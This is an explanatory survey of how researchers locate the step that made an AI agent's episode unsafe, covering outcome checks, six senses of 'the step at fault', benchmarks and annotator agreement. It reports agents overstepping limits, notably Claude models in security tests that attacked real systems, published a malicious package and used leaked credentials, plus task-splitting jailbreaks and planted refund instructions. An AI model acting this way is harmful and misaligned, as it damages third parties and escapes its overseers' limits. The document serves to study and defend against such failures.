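# Finding the step that made an AI agent's episode unsafe

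## Why it is hard to say which step caused the harm

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. It may take dozens of actions to carry out one request. When those actions end in harm, researchers call the task of finding which one caused it failure attribution, or credit assignment if they use the answer to train the agent. The task is difficult because the action that does the damage often depends on earlier ones that looked harmless, and because the usual tests give one overall result for everything the agent did.

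### Episodes, steps and outcome checks

An agent works in a loop, which *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The model receives its context, which consists of the request, the descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. It writes an output, and a surrounding program, the runtime, turns that output into an action, which is either a tool call or a final answer. A tool call returns an observation and may also change the state of the environment, for example by creating a file or sending a message. The runtime adds the action and the observation to the context, and the loop starts again.

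An episode is one run of this loop on a task, from the request to the end. Papers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a run. A step is one action and its result. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), the record of a step holds the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what it observed afterwards. Agents fixing reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps in an episode.

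An outcome check is a rule or program for deciding whether an episode ended safely or successfully. The simplest kind looks at the final state of the environment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by writing that it has booked the flight. The check searches the database for a reservation instead of relying on the agent's message.

Safety checks usually have to examine the actions too. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) labels an episode unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion. Ordinary code checks the criteria it can verify directly, such as the arguments of a tool call, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. Proposed actions that never ran do not count. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for office-style agents, counts prohibited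 attempts as well as realised consequences. If a permission system blocked a forbidden email, the episode could therefore be safe by the first check and unsafe by the second. Both checks label the episode as a whole.

### A salary leak

Here is an invented case. An employee asks an office agent to send a quarterly summary to the finance team. The agent

1. finds the workbook,
2. reads it,
3. exports the whole workbook, salary sheet included,
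4. picks a mailing list that has outside contractors on it,
5. sends the email, and
6. reports success.

Salaries reach outsiders only because steps 3 and 4 both happened. If the agent had sent the whole workbook to finance staff alone, or only the summary to the longer list, no outsider would have seen a salary.

Suppose that on a fresh try this agent exports the whole workbook 60% of the time and, independently, picks the list with contractors 50% of the time. It always sends. Out of 100 fresh tries one would then expect:

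| | List with contractors | Finance staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole workbook | 30 (salaries leak) | 30 |
| Summary only | 20 | 20 |

The risk of harm at the start is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it stays there while the agent finds and reads the workbook. After step 3 only the choice of list remains open, so the risk is 0.5. After step 4 it is 1, because the agent always sends.

An outcome check that finds a salary in a contractor's mailbox returns "unsafe" for the whole episode, without identifying which of the six steps was at fault. The salaries leave the company at step 5, but the agent also sends the email in the 70 tries that do no harm. Step 4 raises the risk most. Correcting either step 3 or step 4 alone would have prevented the leak, and step 3 came first. Any of the three could reasonably be named, and researchers use competing definitions of the step at fault.

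Chance also makes the harmful step hard to identify. A developer who hears of the leak and reruns the task from the start will see nothing wrong seven times out of ten. Real agents also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested something close to the salary case in *SafetyDrift*. They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated workplace tasks and collected 357 episodes. In their opening example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company, though no single step is unsafe. They then asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku, to judge each action with no memory of the earlier ones. On 72 test episodes, it caught 52.6% of those that ended in a violation and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing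 it the three most recent actions raised detection only to 57.9% and increased false alarms to 47.1%.

A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the monitor, because Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps by rules about tools and files, and the monitor relies on the same kind of rules. These rules ignore what an email contained, so a properly cleaned summary could count as a leak, and a judge that correctly let it pass would be marked wrong. The small test set also makes the exact figures less reliable. Still, the low scores make sense, because a judge that sees only "send email" cannot know what the attachment contains.

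People who want to misuse an agent can exploit the same gap. Dai and colleagues describe a user who asks a terminal agent to write a function that returns a deletion command, then to write another that returns the name of the root directory, and finally to run the two together. Each request looks harmless by itself, and the last one does not mention deletion. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 50% to 10%.

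In longer episodes, damage can appear long after the step that caused it. Huo and colleagues point out that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Steps near the end can also look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies failed tasks, explains that later steps inherit the earlier mistake and show stronger signs of error, so a method that scores each step by itself tends to pick a consequence instead of the cause. In the salary case, the most jarring line in the transcript is step 6, a cheerful report of success after a data leak, but that step caused none of the harm.

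### Unsafe and failed are different verdicts

An episode fails when the agent does not complete the task. It is unsafe when the agent causes harm or breaks a safety rule along the way. The salary episode was unsafe but successful, because the finance team got its summary. If the agent had been unable to open the workbook and had given up, the episode would have been safe but unsuccessful.

Agents often complete their task even when the run is unsafe. Zhou and colleagues judged safety and task completion separately in 6,560 runs, each with adversarial content planted in one place, such as a file, a web page or the agent's memory. They found 4,461 runs unsafe, and in 4,344 of those the agent also completed its task. This is partly because the researchers designed each attack so that the original task remained doable. Still, a check for completion would have passed almost every unsafe run in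 the set.

Agents also break rules in episodes scored as successes when nobody is attacking them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service that scores an agent largely on whether it reached the right end state. Across three models tested as agents, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. The paper defines violations broadly, to include breaking the company's policy and inventing data, but also misdescribing the policy to a customer or ignoring a stated preference. The counts also depend on a language model's reading of the transcripts. Few of these violations would qualify as a safety incident, but they show that an agent can leave the database correct without following proper procedure.

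An episode can be safe even when the agent encounters danger. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that an agent can meet a malicious instruction, recognise it and handle it correctly.

Much of the research on locating faulty steps uses failed episodes, so its results need care when applied to unsafe ones. Explaining a failure means finding what kept the agent from its goal, but in the salary leak the agent reached its goal.

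### Credit assignment

The problem is older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A program that learns chess from wins and losses faces the same problem, because a loss doesn't show which moves to change. Giving every move an equal share of the blame works only if the moves act more or less independently, which they don't in chess.

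Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, developed around this difficulty. A central idea is the value of a state, the total reward the program can expect from there on. Temporal-difference learning, which *TRACE* (2026) credits to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, estimates how each transition changes that value. A related quantity is the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the value after the program chooses action a there.

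The salary case fits this scheme if the leak counts as a reward of −1 and everything else as 0. The value is then −0.3 at the start, −0.5 after step 3 and −1 after step 4. The advantage is −0.2 for step 3, −0.5 for step 4 and 0 for the other steps, which adds up to −0.7. The remaining −0.3 is the risk the employee took on by giving this agent this task, and it belongs to no step.

This example gives the values, but for a real agent someone has to estimate them, and common training methods do not. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, explains that these methods take the reward at the end of an episode and assign the same credit to every token (a word or word fragment the model wrote). This is crude but works well enough for a short answer. But agents work through 10 to 100 turns or more, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct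 actions after it. Rewarding only completion would be worse in the salary case, because the agent would get the full reward and training would make steps 3 and 4 more likely.

Credit assignment in reinforcement learning concerns an action's average effect across many episodes. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. A training run supplies thousands of episodes to learn from, but after an accident there may be only one.

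### Who needs step labels, and where they come from

A step label is a mark or score for how much a step is to blame. Developers who debug agents want step labels so they know where to intervene, and some repair systems restart the agent from the step they identify as faulty. People who train agents want labels for the reason Zhang gives.

The problem is harder for people who supervise agents while they work, because they must act before the harm occurs and without knowing how the episode will end. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *StepSafe* that an outcome label doesn't show which step warrants an intervention or which earlier evidence would justify it. A monitor can also intervene too early. In one of their examples, the agent has to read personal data for an authorised report, so a monitor that stops it at that point blocks legitimate work. In the salary case, an alarm at step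 2 would have prevented the leak but also the summary.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for reports on the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and for a root cause analysis, but didn't describe how to do one. They want investigators to examine the agent's training, instructions and tools as well as its actions. On this view, a mailing list that mixes staff and contractors is part of the explanation for the salary leak.

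Even with a full record of an episode, it may not be obvious which step caused the harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published its analysis of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. In July the company had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It then read the transcripts more closely and re-ran models from chosen points with altered evidence. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. One model had called off its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran that episode, the model mostly carried on, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

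The methods for producing step labels differ mainly in what they take as evidence. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts those for failed episodes into four types: comparing patterns across runs, reasoning by a language model, fine-tuned models and intervention. A somewhat finer division is useful:

- People can read the transcript and mark the step at fault, as annotators did for the benchmark Who&When.
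- A language model can do the same reading as a judge.
- Researchers can trace which earlier parts of the context influenced the harmful action.
- They can go back to a chosen step, change it or let the agent decide again, and see whether the harm recurs.
- Where several steps act together, as steps 3 and 4 do, they can calculate a share of the blame for each.
- With enough labels from any of these sources, they can train a model to score every step of a new episode, including one that is still under way.

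## Deciding what the label should mean

Researchers use "the step at fault" in at least six senses, so two people can agree on everything that happened in an episode and still mark different steps. Anyone who wants step labels has to choose a sense before choosing a method. The table applies all six senses to the salary leak, in which the agent exported the whole workbook (step 3), picked a mailing list that included contractors (step 4) and sent the email (step 5).

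| Sense | Definition | In the salary leak |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | The earliest step whose correction alone would have prevented the harm | Step 3 |
| First unsafe step | The earliest step that breaks a safety rule, judged on what was known at the time | Step 3 if the rule forbids exporting salary data, step 5 if it forbids sending them to outsiders |
| Point of commitment | The latest step at which letting the same agent decide again would still change the likely outcome | Step 4 |
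| Point of no return | The step after which no available action can prevent the harm | Step 5 |
| Earliest source of risk | The first factor that introduced the unsafe condition | Arguably before step 1: a list that mixes staff and contractors |
| Contributing steps | Every step that made the harm more likely | Steps 3 and 4 |

### What each sense is good for

Much of the research on failed tasks looks for the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defined it formally for Who&When, a benchmark of 184 hand-labelled failures. A mistake at step t is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too, turns the failed episode into a success. Everything before t stays the same. The label is the earliest decisive step. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success, this is the smallest t for which Z(original) = 1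 and Z(repaired at t) = 0. In safety work, Z = 1 can stand for harm instead.

Taken literally, the clause about later actions can make a harmless slip count as the decisive step. Suppose the office agent had first opened last year's workbook, noticed the mistake, and switched to the right one. If that slip is corrected and every later action is made correct too, no salaries leak, so the slip counts as decisive. This problem goes away if only one step is corrected and the agent then carries on as it otherwise would.

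Harmless mistakes are common. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed episodes, and the annotators found 381. Each episode had one critical error. Of the other 331 mistakes, the agents later repaired 205, and another 22 stayed uncorrected but affected nothing that followed.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, handle such slips by marking all failures and then choosing the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. In one Who&When episode, the original annotators had marked a failure that the system got around by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues instead marked a later error involving an invented file path. Such a step is a good place for a developer to start, since fixing it would have been enough.

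People who build guardrails, programs that check each proposed action before it runs, need a deadline. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use the "first hazard step", the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if it ran. Their annotators followed three rules:

- The step must involve a concrete hazard. An action that merely looks sensitive or unsafe does not count.
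- It must be the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary by itself, given the evidence in the episode.
- If the record does not support a reliable decision, the episode keeps its overall label but drops out of the timing results.

Under these rules, the first hazard step in the salary leak is step 5, because exporting a workbook counts only as sensitive. A company that forbids copying salary data out of the workbook would mark step 3. Lin and colleagues count how often a guardrail intervenes before the marked step, so one that acts at step 4 would be early under these rules but late under the company's. Reviewers still disagree sometimes, even with written rules. On the three benchmarks where two people reviewed the labels, they chose the same step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases.

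*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) distinguishes the step where an agent decides on an action from the step where it carries that action out. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out a decision made in the step before. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, which can be found by re-running the episode from different steps.

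In the salary leak, if the agent chooses the mailing list again at step 4, it avoids the harm half the time. Repeating the decision at step 5 changes nothing, because this agent always sends. If it instead stopped to check the recipients half the time, the point of commitment would move to step 5. This sense suits people who want to change how an agent behaves, because it marks the last decision where the agent might still have avoided the harm.

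At the point of commitment someone else can still prevent the harm, for instance by blocking the email, but at the point of no return nobody can. The location of the point of no return depends largely on the environment. A mail system that held outgoing messages for ten minutes would move it past step 5. Dhodapkar and Pishori use the phrase in a looser, statistical sense, for a state from which the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. The office agent enters such a state after step 4, while the email is still unsent. Their figures also reflect the tasks they chose. All 100 of their research and communication runs ended in a violation, so it is unsurprising that even a mildly risky state in that group came out at 85.1%.

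Investigators may want to go back further than any of these steps. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels 497 unsafe simulated episodes in a fixed causal order. Annotators name the risk source (the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition), then the failure mode (the main unsafe behaviour), then the real-world harm. In one episode, a hidden instruction leads the agent to skip verification and post an unverified summary to a chat server. The hidden instruction is the risk source, and the skipped check is part of the failure mode. Risk sources fall into four families: user input, what the agent observes, external entities, and the agent's own reasoning.

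These labels describe the whole episode and carry no step number, so they help explain an incident but don't show where to intervene. They also seem harder to get right than the overall verdict. When reviewers audited the full benchmark of 1,000 episodes, they changed 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels.

Another option is to label every step that contributed. This needs some limit, because the leak also required the agent to find and read the workbook, and nobody would call those steps faulty. Counting only steps that raised the risk leaves steps 3 and 4. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that deleting a step to see whether the harm disappears is a poor test, because it puts the agent in a situation unlike any it normally meets. It also points out that a step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can still have a large total effect by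 influencing what the agent chooses later. If the agent had read an outdated note describing the list as staff-only, reading the note would be such a step.

For each episode, Barke and colleagues store a list of this kind that runs from the first unrecovered failure to the last. The list suits an incident report, but a repair tool or a training method usually also needs a measure of how much each step mattered, which requires a way to divide the blame among the steps.

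### Choices that move the label

Most of these definitions refer to "the harm", so the outcome check has to be defined first. For the salary leak, the check might be whether a salary figure reached someone outside the company. If the company instead forbids emailing the salary sheet to anyone, 60 of the 100 fresh tries are unsafe rather than 30, and the choice of mailing list no longer matters. Step 3 becomes the point of commitment as well as the decisive step, although the agent did the same things.

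A good check also has to distinguish what is forbidden from what looks risky. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built several versions of the same task, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is unauthorised. They check the tool calls and the resulting state of the environment against each task's rules about forbidden states. Under their formal definition, a forbidden side effect counts even if the agent only proposed it.

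The evidence that settles whether an action is allowed may appear only partway through the episode, so a check based on the wording of the request would mislabel some of these tasks. Agents make a similar error. GPT-5.5 passed the safety check on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. If a language model applies the check, its errors also affect the labels, which is why Shah prefers rules.

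The number of steps to choose from depends on how the log divides the episode. In Barke and colleagues' benchmark, customer-service episodes have a median of 36 steps. Episodes from Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, have a median of 3, because a Flash step follows the troubleshooting guide and covers about 8 smaller steps. In a three-step log, a random guess would be right about a third of the time. A correct answer would also be less useful than in a more detailed log, because the developer would still have to search inside the step. If the office agent's log combined steps 3, 4 and 5 into "share the summary", the decisive step, the point of commitment and the point of no return would all be the same step.

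Researchers also disagree about what counts as a step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* counts each model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read or write, and branch as a separate step. Qi and colleagues allow a step to consist of only the environment's response. Two annotators who blame the same mistake can therefore choose step numbers that differ by one, because one marks the decision and the other marks the call that carried it out. On Lin and colleagues' three double-reviewed benchmarks, agreement rises to between 89.6% and 95.1% if labels one step apart count as a match.

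Another choice is who or what can be at fault. In Who&When, the label always names an agent and a step. Barke and colleagues also allow other causes. They attribute 33.3% of their customer-service failures to under-specified user intent, meaning that the agent lacked information it needed, and 14.3% of the Flash failures to system faults such as an unreachable service. Qi and colleagues have a category for cases in which the agent acted reasonably and the environment returned something abnormal. Without such categories, annotators have to blame an agent for failures caused by the user or the environment.

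The labelled step may also have been reasonable at the time. Suppose the mailing list was called "Finance team" and gave no sign that it included outsiders. Choosing it was then reasonable, even though it raised the risk from 0.5 to 1. The point of commitment and the point of no return can fall on such a step because they depend only on what would have happened. The decisive step can be reasonable too, unless the annotator also requires the action to be a mistake, as Zhang and colleagues do.

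The first unsafe step should be chosen using only what was known at the time, but this rule isn't always followed. Lin and colleagues' reviewers used the consequences of each action as well as the evidence in the episode. Hindsight does little harm when the aim is to repair a system, since the mailing list needs fixing either way, but a guardrail has to act before the consequences are known.

### A real case: the malicious package

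One of the security-test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 shows how much the answers can differ. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The prompt also did not limit where the model could search.

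In the numbering used by Anthropic's later assessment, the model reached the internet at action 30. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, under the name of a package that someone at the fictional company would install. At action 81, it noted signs that the registry was real. At action 82, it reasoned that uploading to the real registry would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

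The model spent most of the next 1,300 actions trying to get an account and published the package between actions 1395 and 1450. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

| Sense | What it gives in this incident |
|---|---|
| Earliest source of risk | The open internet connection, before action 1 |
| Decisive step | The plan at actions 60–69, or the dismissal of doubt at action 82 if the plan was reasonable when the model made it |
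| First unsafe step | The upload, or earlier attempts to obtain money for a phone number (actions 300–560), depending on the rule |
| Point of commitment | Somewhere between action 67 and the upload |
| Point of no return | The upload for the 15 installations, the use of the leaked credentials (actions 1456–1560) for the database |
| Contributing factors | The connection, the missing limits, the plan, the dismissal of doubt and the upload, among others |

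Whether the plan was a mistake depends on what the model had reason to believe. Anthropic thinks that publishing the package may have been the intended solution to the exercise, in which case the plan was wrong only because the registry was real. The model's written reasoning mostly called its surroundings simulated. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output by itself, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The model therefore had good reason to doubt that its surroundings were simulated, even if it believed what it wrote. During the run, it clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

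The point of commitment is harder to locate. Anthropic re-ran the model for five turns from action 67, just before it committed to the plan. The model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of those re-runs, whether or not the researchers had added evidence that the internet was real, so the plan was not yet certain to go ahead. In re-runs from points near the harmful actions, the model never stopped without prompting. These results give only a rough range for the point of commitment, since five turns is a short test in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

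The model could still be stopped after that point. A reminder of the exercise's limits, placed right before its next action, stopped it in 90% of re-runs. In another test, with a line stating plainly that a host was on the public internet, the model never used the original upload route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route instead. An agent can therefore have passed its point of commitment and still be well short of the point of no return.

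The choice of sense also affects who gets the blame. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which fits a search for the earliest source. In September it still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it treated the models' behaviour as a second failure. New evidence accounts for much of the change. The two failures need different fixes. Isolating the test from the internet would have prevented this incident, but a model that explains away evidence about its situation could cause harm elsewhere.

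Some contributing factors predate the test. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, and now thinks this probably made the model's behaviour worse. A label that can identify only one of the agent's actions can't record such a cause.

### When no single step qualifies

Some harms consist entirely of acceptable parts, like the leak in Dhodapkar and Pishori's opening example. Such an episode has no first unsafe step unless a rule covers the combination, in which case the label goes on whichever part came last. If a rule forbids preparing an email with salary data for outsiders, the office agent breaks it at step 4, when it picks the list. If the agent had picked the list first and then exported the workbook, the export would have broken the rule. The decisive step, which is the earliest step that could have prevented the harm, would change from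 the export to the choice of list.

An episode can have no decisive step when two actions would each cause the same harm on their own. Suppose the agent had also copied the original workbook to a folder that the contractors could open. Correcting only the email or only the folder copy would still leave the salaries exposed, so neither step is decisive, though both were wrong.

Omissions are hard to label for a different reason, because the fault lies in something the agent never did. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to a backup program. The agent finished when its tests passed, but it hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login stayed valid for too long. It could have added that check at many points between writing the login code and finishing, so marking the final step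 would misrepresent where the work went wrong.

Such cases may be more common than forbidden actions, at least in coding. Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, Feng and colleagues found a missing safety action in 56.92% and a forbidden action in 30.00%. A language model assigned these categories, and the choice between them depends partly on wording. One could describe login code that accepts expired sessions as an unsafe change or as a missing check. At least 6% of the runs received both labels.

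Feng and colleagues label each episode in their benchmark with a set of missing actions and no step number. Four in five of the unsafe episodes are missing more than one action. Leaving out the step number did not remove all disagreement about the labels. Two experienced software engineers agreed on the complete set in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences.

If a label must locate an omission, an interval is usually more accurate than a single step. In another of the security-test incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission. It should have checked between finding the company's website, around action 1816, and starting its attack, which was under way by action 1838. The missing check clearly mattered. When Anthropic re-ran the episode with a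 notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the runs that still did so only read data.

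## Labelling steps by hand

Most of the step labels that researchers treat as correct come from people who read an episode and mark where it went wrong. Researchers score automatic methods against these labels, so any doubt about the labels also applies to the scores. Careful readers often mark different steps, especially in long episodes. Nearly all of the evidence concerns failed tasks. Two benchmarks, HINTBench and StepShield, cover unsafe behaviour, but their makers deliberately inserted most of it.

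### How a labelling project runs

Annotators have to understand what the agent was trying to do and what it should have done instead. Three experts in AI agents labelled the episodes in Who&When, which come from multi-agent systems, where several agents take turns on a shared task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a similar benchmark of 220 failures, labelled by three people who had at least a year's experience developing and debugging such systems.

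*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hired three experts through the freelance site Upwork to label its benchmark, MP-Bench, after interviewing candidates and having them label test episodes. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from Who&When, used 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science to label more than a thousand long episodes.

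Annotators follow a written guideline to decide which of several possible steps to mark. Under the Who&When guideline, they first choose an agent and then one of its steps. If several agents made mistakes, they choose the one whose mistake was most serious. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they must still choose one. This procedure doesn't quite match the benchmark's formal definition, which takes the earliest decisive step by any agent. Annotators can end up marking a later, more glaring mistake by one agent instead of an earlier decisive mistake by another.

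Guidelines also have to cover trial and error. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, so testing a false hypothesis is not an error. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) excuse a first unsuccessful search but mark every repetition of the same query as an error.

Small differences between guidelines can move the label to a distant step. Suppose a second office agent had the job of checking recipients before anything left the company, and it approved the salary email. Under the LongRCA rules, the missed check is background, and the label stays on the step that introduced the mistake. Chen and colleagues would label the missed check, because the episode was still recoverable until then.

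Using the guideline, annotators label episodes independently. The MP-Bench experts spent about 31 minutes on each long episode (33 steps on average) and 14 minutes on each short one. A LongRCA label typically took 30 to 40 minutes, even though the students had summaries written by a language model to help them navigate the log. At that rate, the project's 1,343 usable labels took roughly 670 to 900 hours.

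Some logs don't contain enough information for a reliable label. The logs in Who&When record what the agents wrote but leave out the instructions and context they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the episodes can't be labelled reliably as a result.

Projects differ most in how they settle disagreements. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues gave each of three experts a third of the episodes and asked them to set aside any labels they doubted. The experts discussed those labels until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then each checked another's work. Chen and colleagues used almost the same procedure. Qi and colleagues took a majority vote among three annotators. The LongRCA team kept labels that matched and had two experts decide the rest.

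Projects discard episodes that they cannot label. Yeh and colleagues removed 12 of 100 failures because the agent had not caused them. Some came from a search service that always timed out. The LongRCA team removed 60 of 1,200 episodes because the cause remained ambiguous or the labels were invalid or poorly supported.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two annotators give the same label. This can look impressive when there are only two options, since people would often agree by guessing. Kappa corrects for that:

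kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. In *HINTBench*, for example, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to accept or reject 1,147 candidate episodes. All three agreed on 816. They split two to one on the other 331, so only one of the three pairs agreed on each of those. The average agreement between pairs was therefore (816 + 331/3) / 1,147, or 80.76%.

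The published figures imply that the annotators accepted about 70% of episodes. Two people who each accepted 70% at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of episodes, so kappa is (0.8076 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.54.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For HINTBench this is 1 − 0.1924/0.42, which is again 0.54. Alpha is practical for step labels because it still works when some annotators skip some episodes, and it can treat labels on nearby steps as a smaller disagreement than labels on distant ones. If one annotator marks step 3 of the salary leak, an ordinary kappa counts the disagreement as equally large whether another marks step 4 or step 6.

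The same percentage agreement can give very different kappas. If two annotators each had to pick one of ten equally likely steps, they would agree by chance 10% of the time, and agreement of 80.76% would give a kappa of 0.79. A kappa for accepting an episode is therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree on a step.

Some papers report annotator agreement on a broader judgement than which step was at fault. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked the root cause of failures by agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, but the reported kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 measure agreement on whether the agent completed its task.

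### Agreement on natural failures

Who&When has no first-round agreement figure for the whole set, because only one expert labelled each episode at first. The best indication of difficulty is that the experts doubted 15% to 30% of their own labels, depending on the expert. Together they spent about 84 hours on the 184 episodes.

In TraceElephant, first-round alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the episodes evenly among the three annotators. Only episodes labelled by at least two annotators can contribute to alpha, so it is unclear how many of the 220 episodes these figures cover.

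MP-Bench is easier to interpret because all three experts labelled all 289 episodes. They judged each step separately and could flag as many as they liked. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, any given colleague had also flagged it a little less than half the time.

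LongRCA has longer episodes, with a median of 145 steps against 10 in Who&When. Two or three students labelled each of 294 episodes, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They agreed on the responsible role, such as the planner or the agent that books accommodation, in 66.1%.

Differences in numbering explain little of this disagreement. Of the pairs of students who named different steps, only 16.8% chose steps within five of each other. When two students blamed different roles, the median distance between their labels was 42 steps, so they were mostly pointing at different mistakes. Even when they blamed the same role, they chose the same step only 59% of the time.

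These students worked from a common definition and had practised on 100 other episodes, where the labels matched in 24.7% of pairs. Most of the benchmark also lacks a second independent label, since 747 of the 1,041 episodes with usable labels received only one in the main round. Reviewers did later re-examine every episode that the team kept.

Some projects report much better agreement after giving annotators draft labels to start from. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each failed episode and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the kind of label. These high figures may partly reflect trust in the draft, because two reviewers who both accept a mistaken label will agree with each other.

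Qi and colleagues also used drafts from a model. Their three annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On longer episodes with more code, kappa was 0.674 even with the model's help.

### Planted faults

Wang and colleagues created most of HINTBench artificially. They had a language model generate safe episodes. They then changed one to three steps so that the agent did something risky without being attacked, such as paying money without confirming the recipient, and generated a complete episode around the change. This process determined the location of each fault. The annotators decided whether to accept the finished episode, so the kappa of 0.54 does not measure how well they agreed on the step.

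Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, also chose the location of each violation in advance. Their 9,429 episodes show coding agents at work and are at most 20 steps long. To create an unsafe episode, they told a language model which violation to include and at which step the agent should depart from its task. Four of the paper's authors, all with security backgrounds, then reviewed the results and agreed on the step of departure with a kappa of 0.82. Felicia and colleagues write in the main text that the reviewers examined every episode, but in an appendix they write that the reviewers examined only those flagged by an automatic check and a 20% sample of the rest.

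The table shows these figures beside those for natural failures. It also includes two projects on failed tasks. In *CodeTracer* (2026), two people labelled a random 15% of the episodes, and in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two people labelled every episode.

| Project | Faults | What annotators agreed or disagreed on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | Step that introduced the error | 40.3% exact |
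| TraceElephant | Natural | Decisive step | alpha 0.64 |
| *CodeTracer* | Natural | Critical step | kappa 0.73 |
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | Natural | First mistake | kappa 0.73 |
| HINTBench | Mostly planted | Whether to accept the episode | kappa 0.54 |
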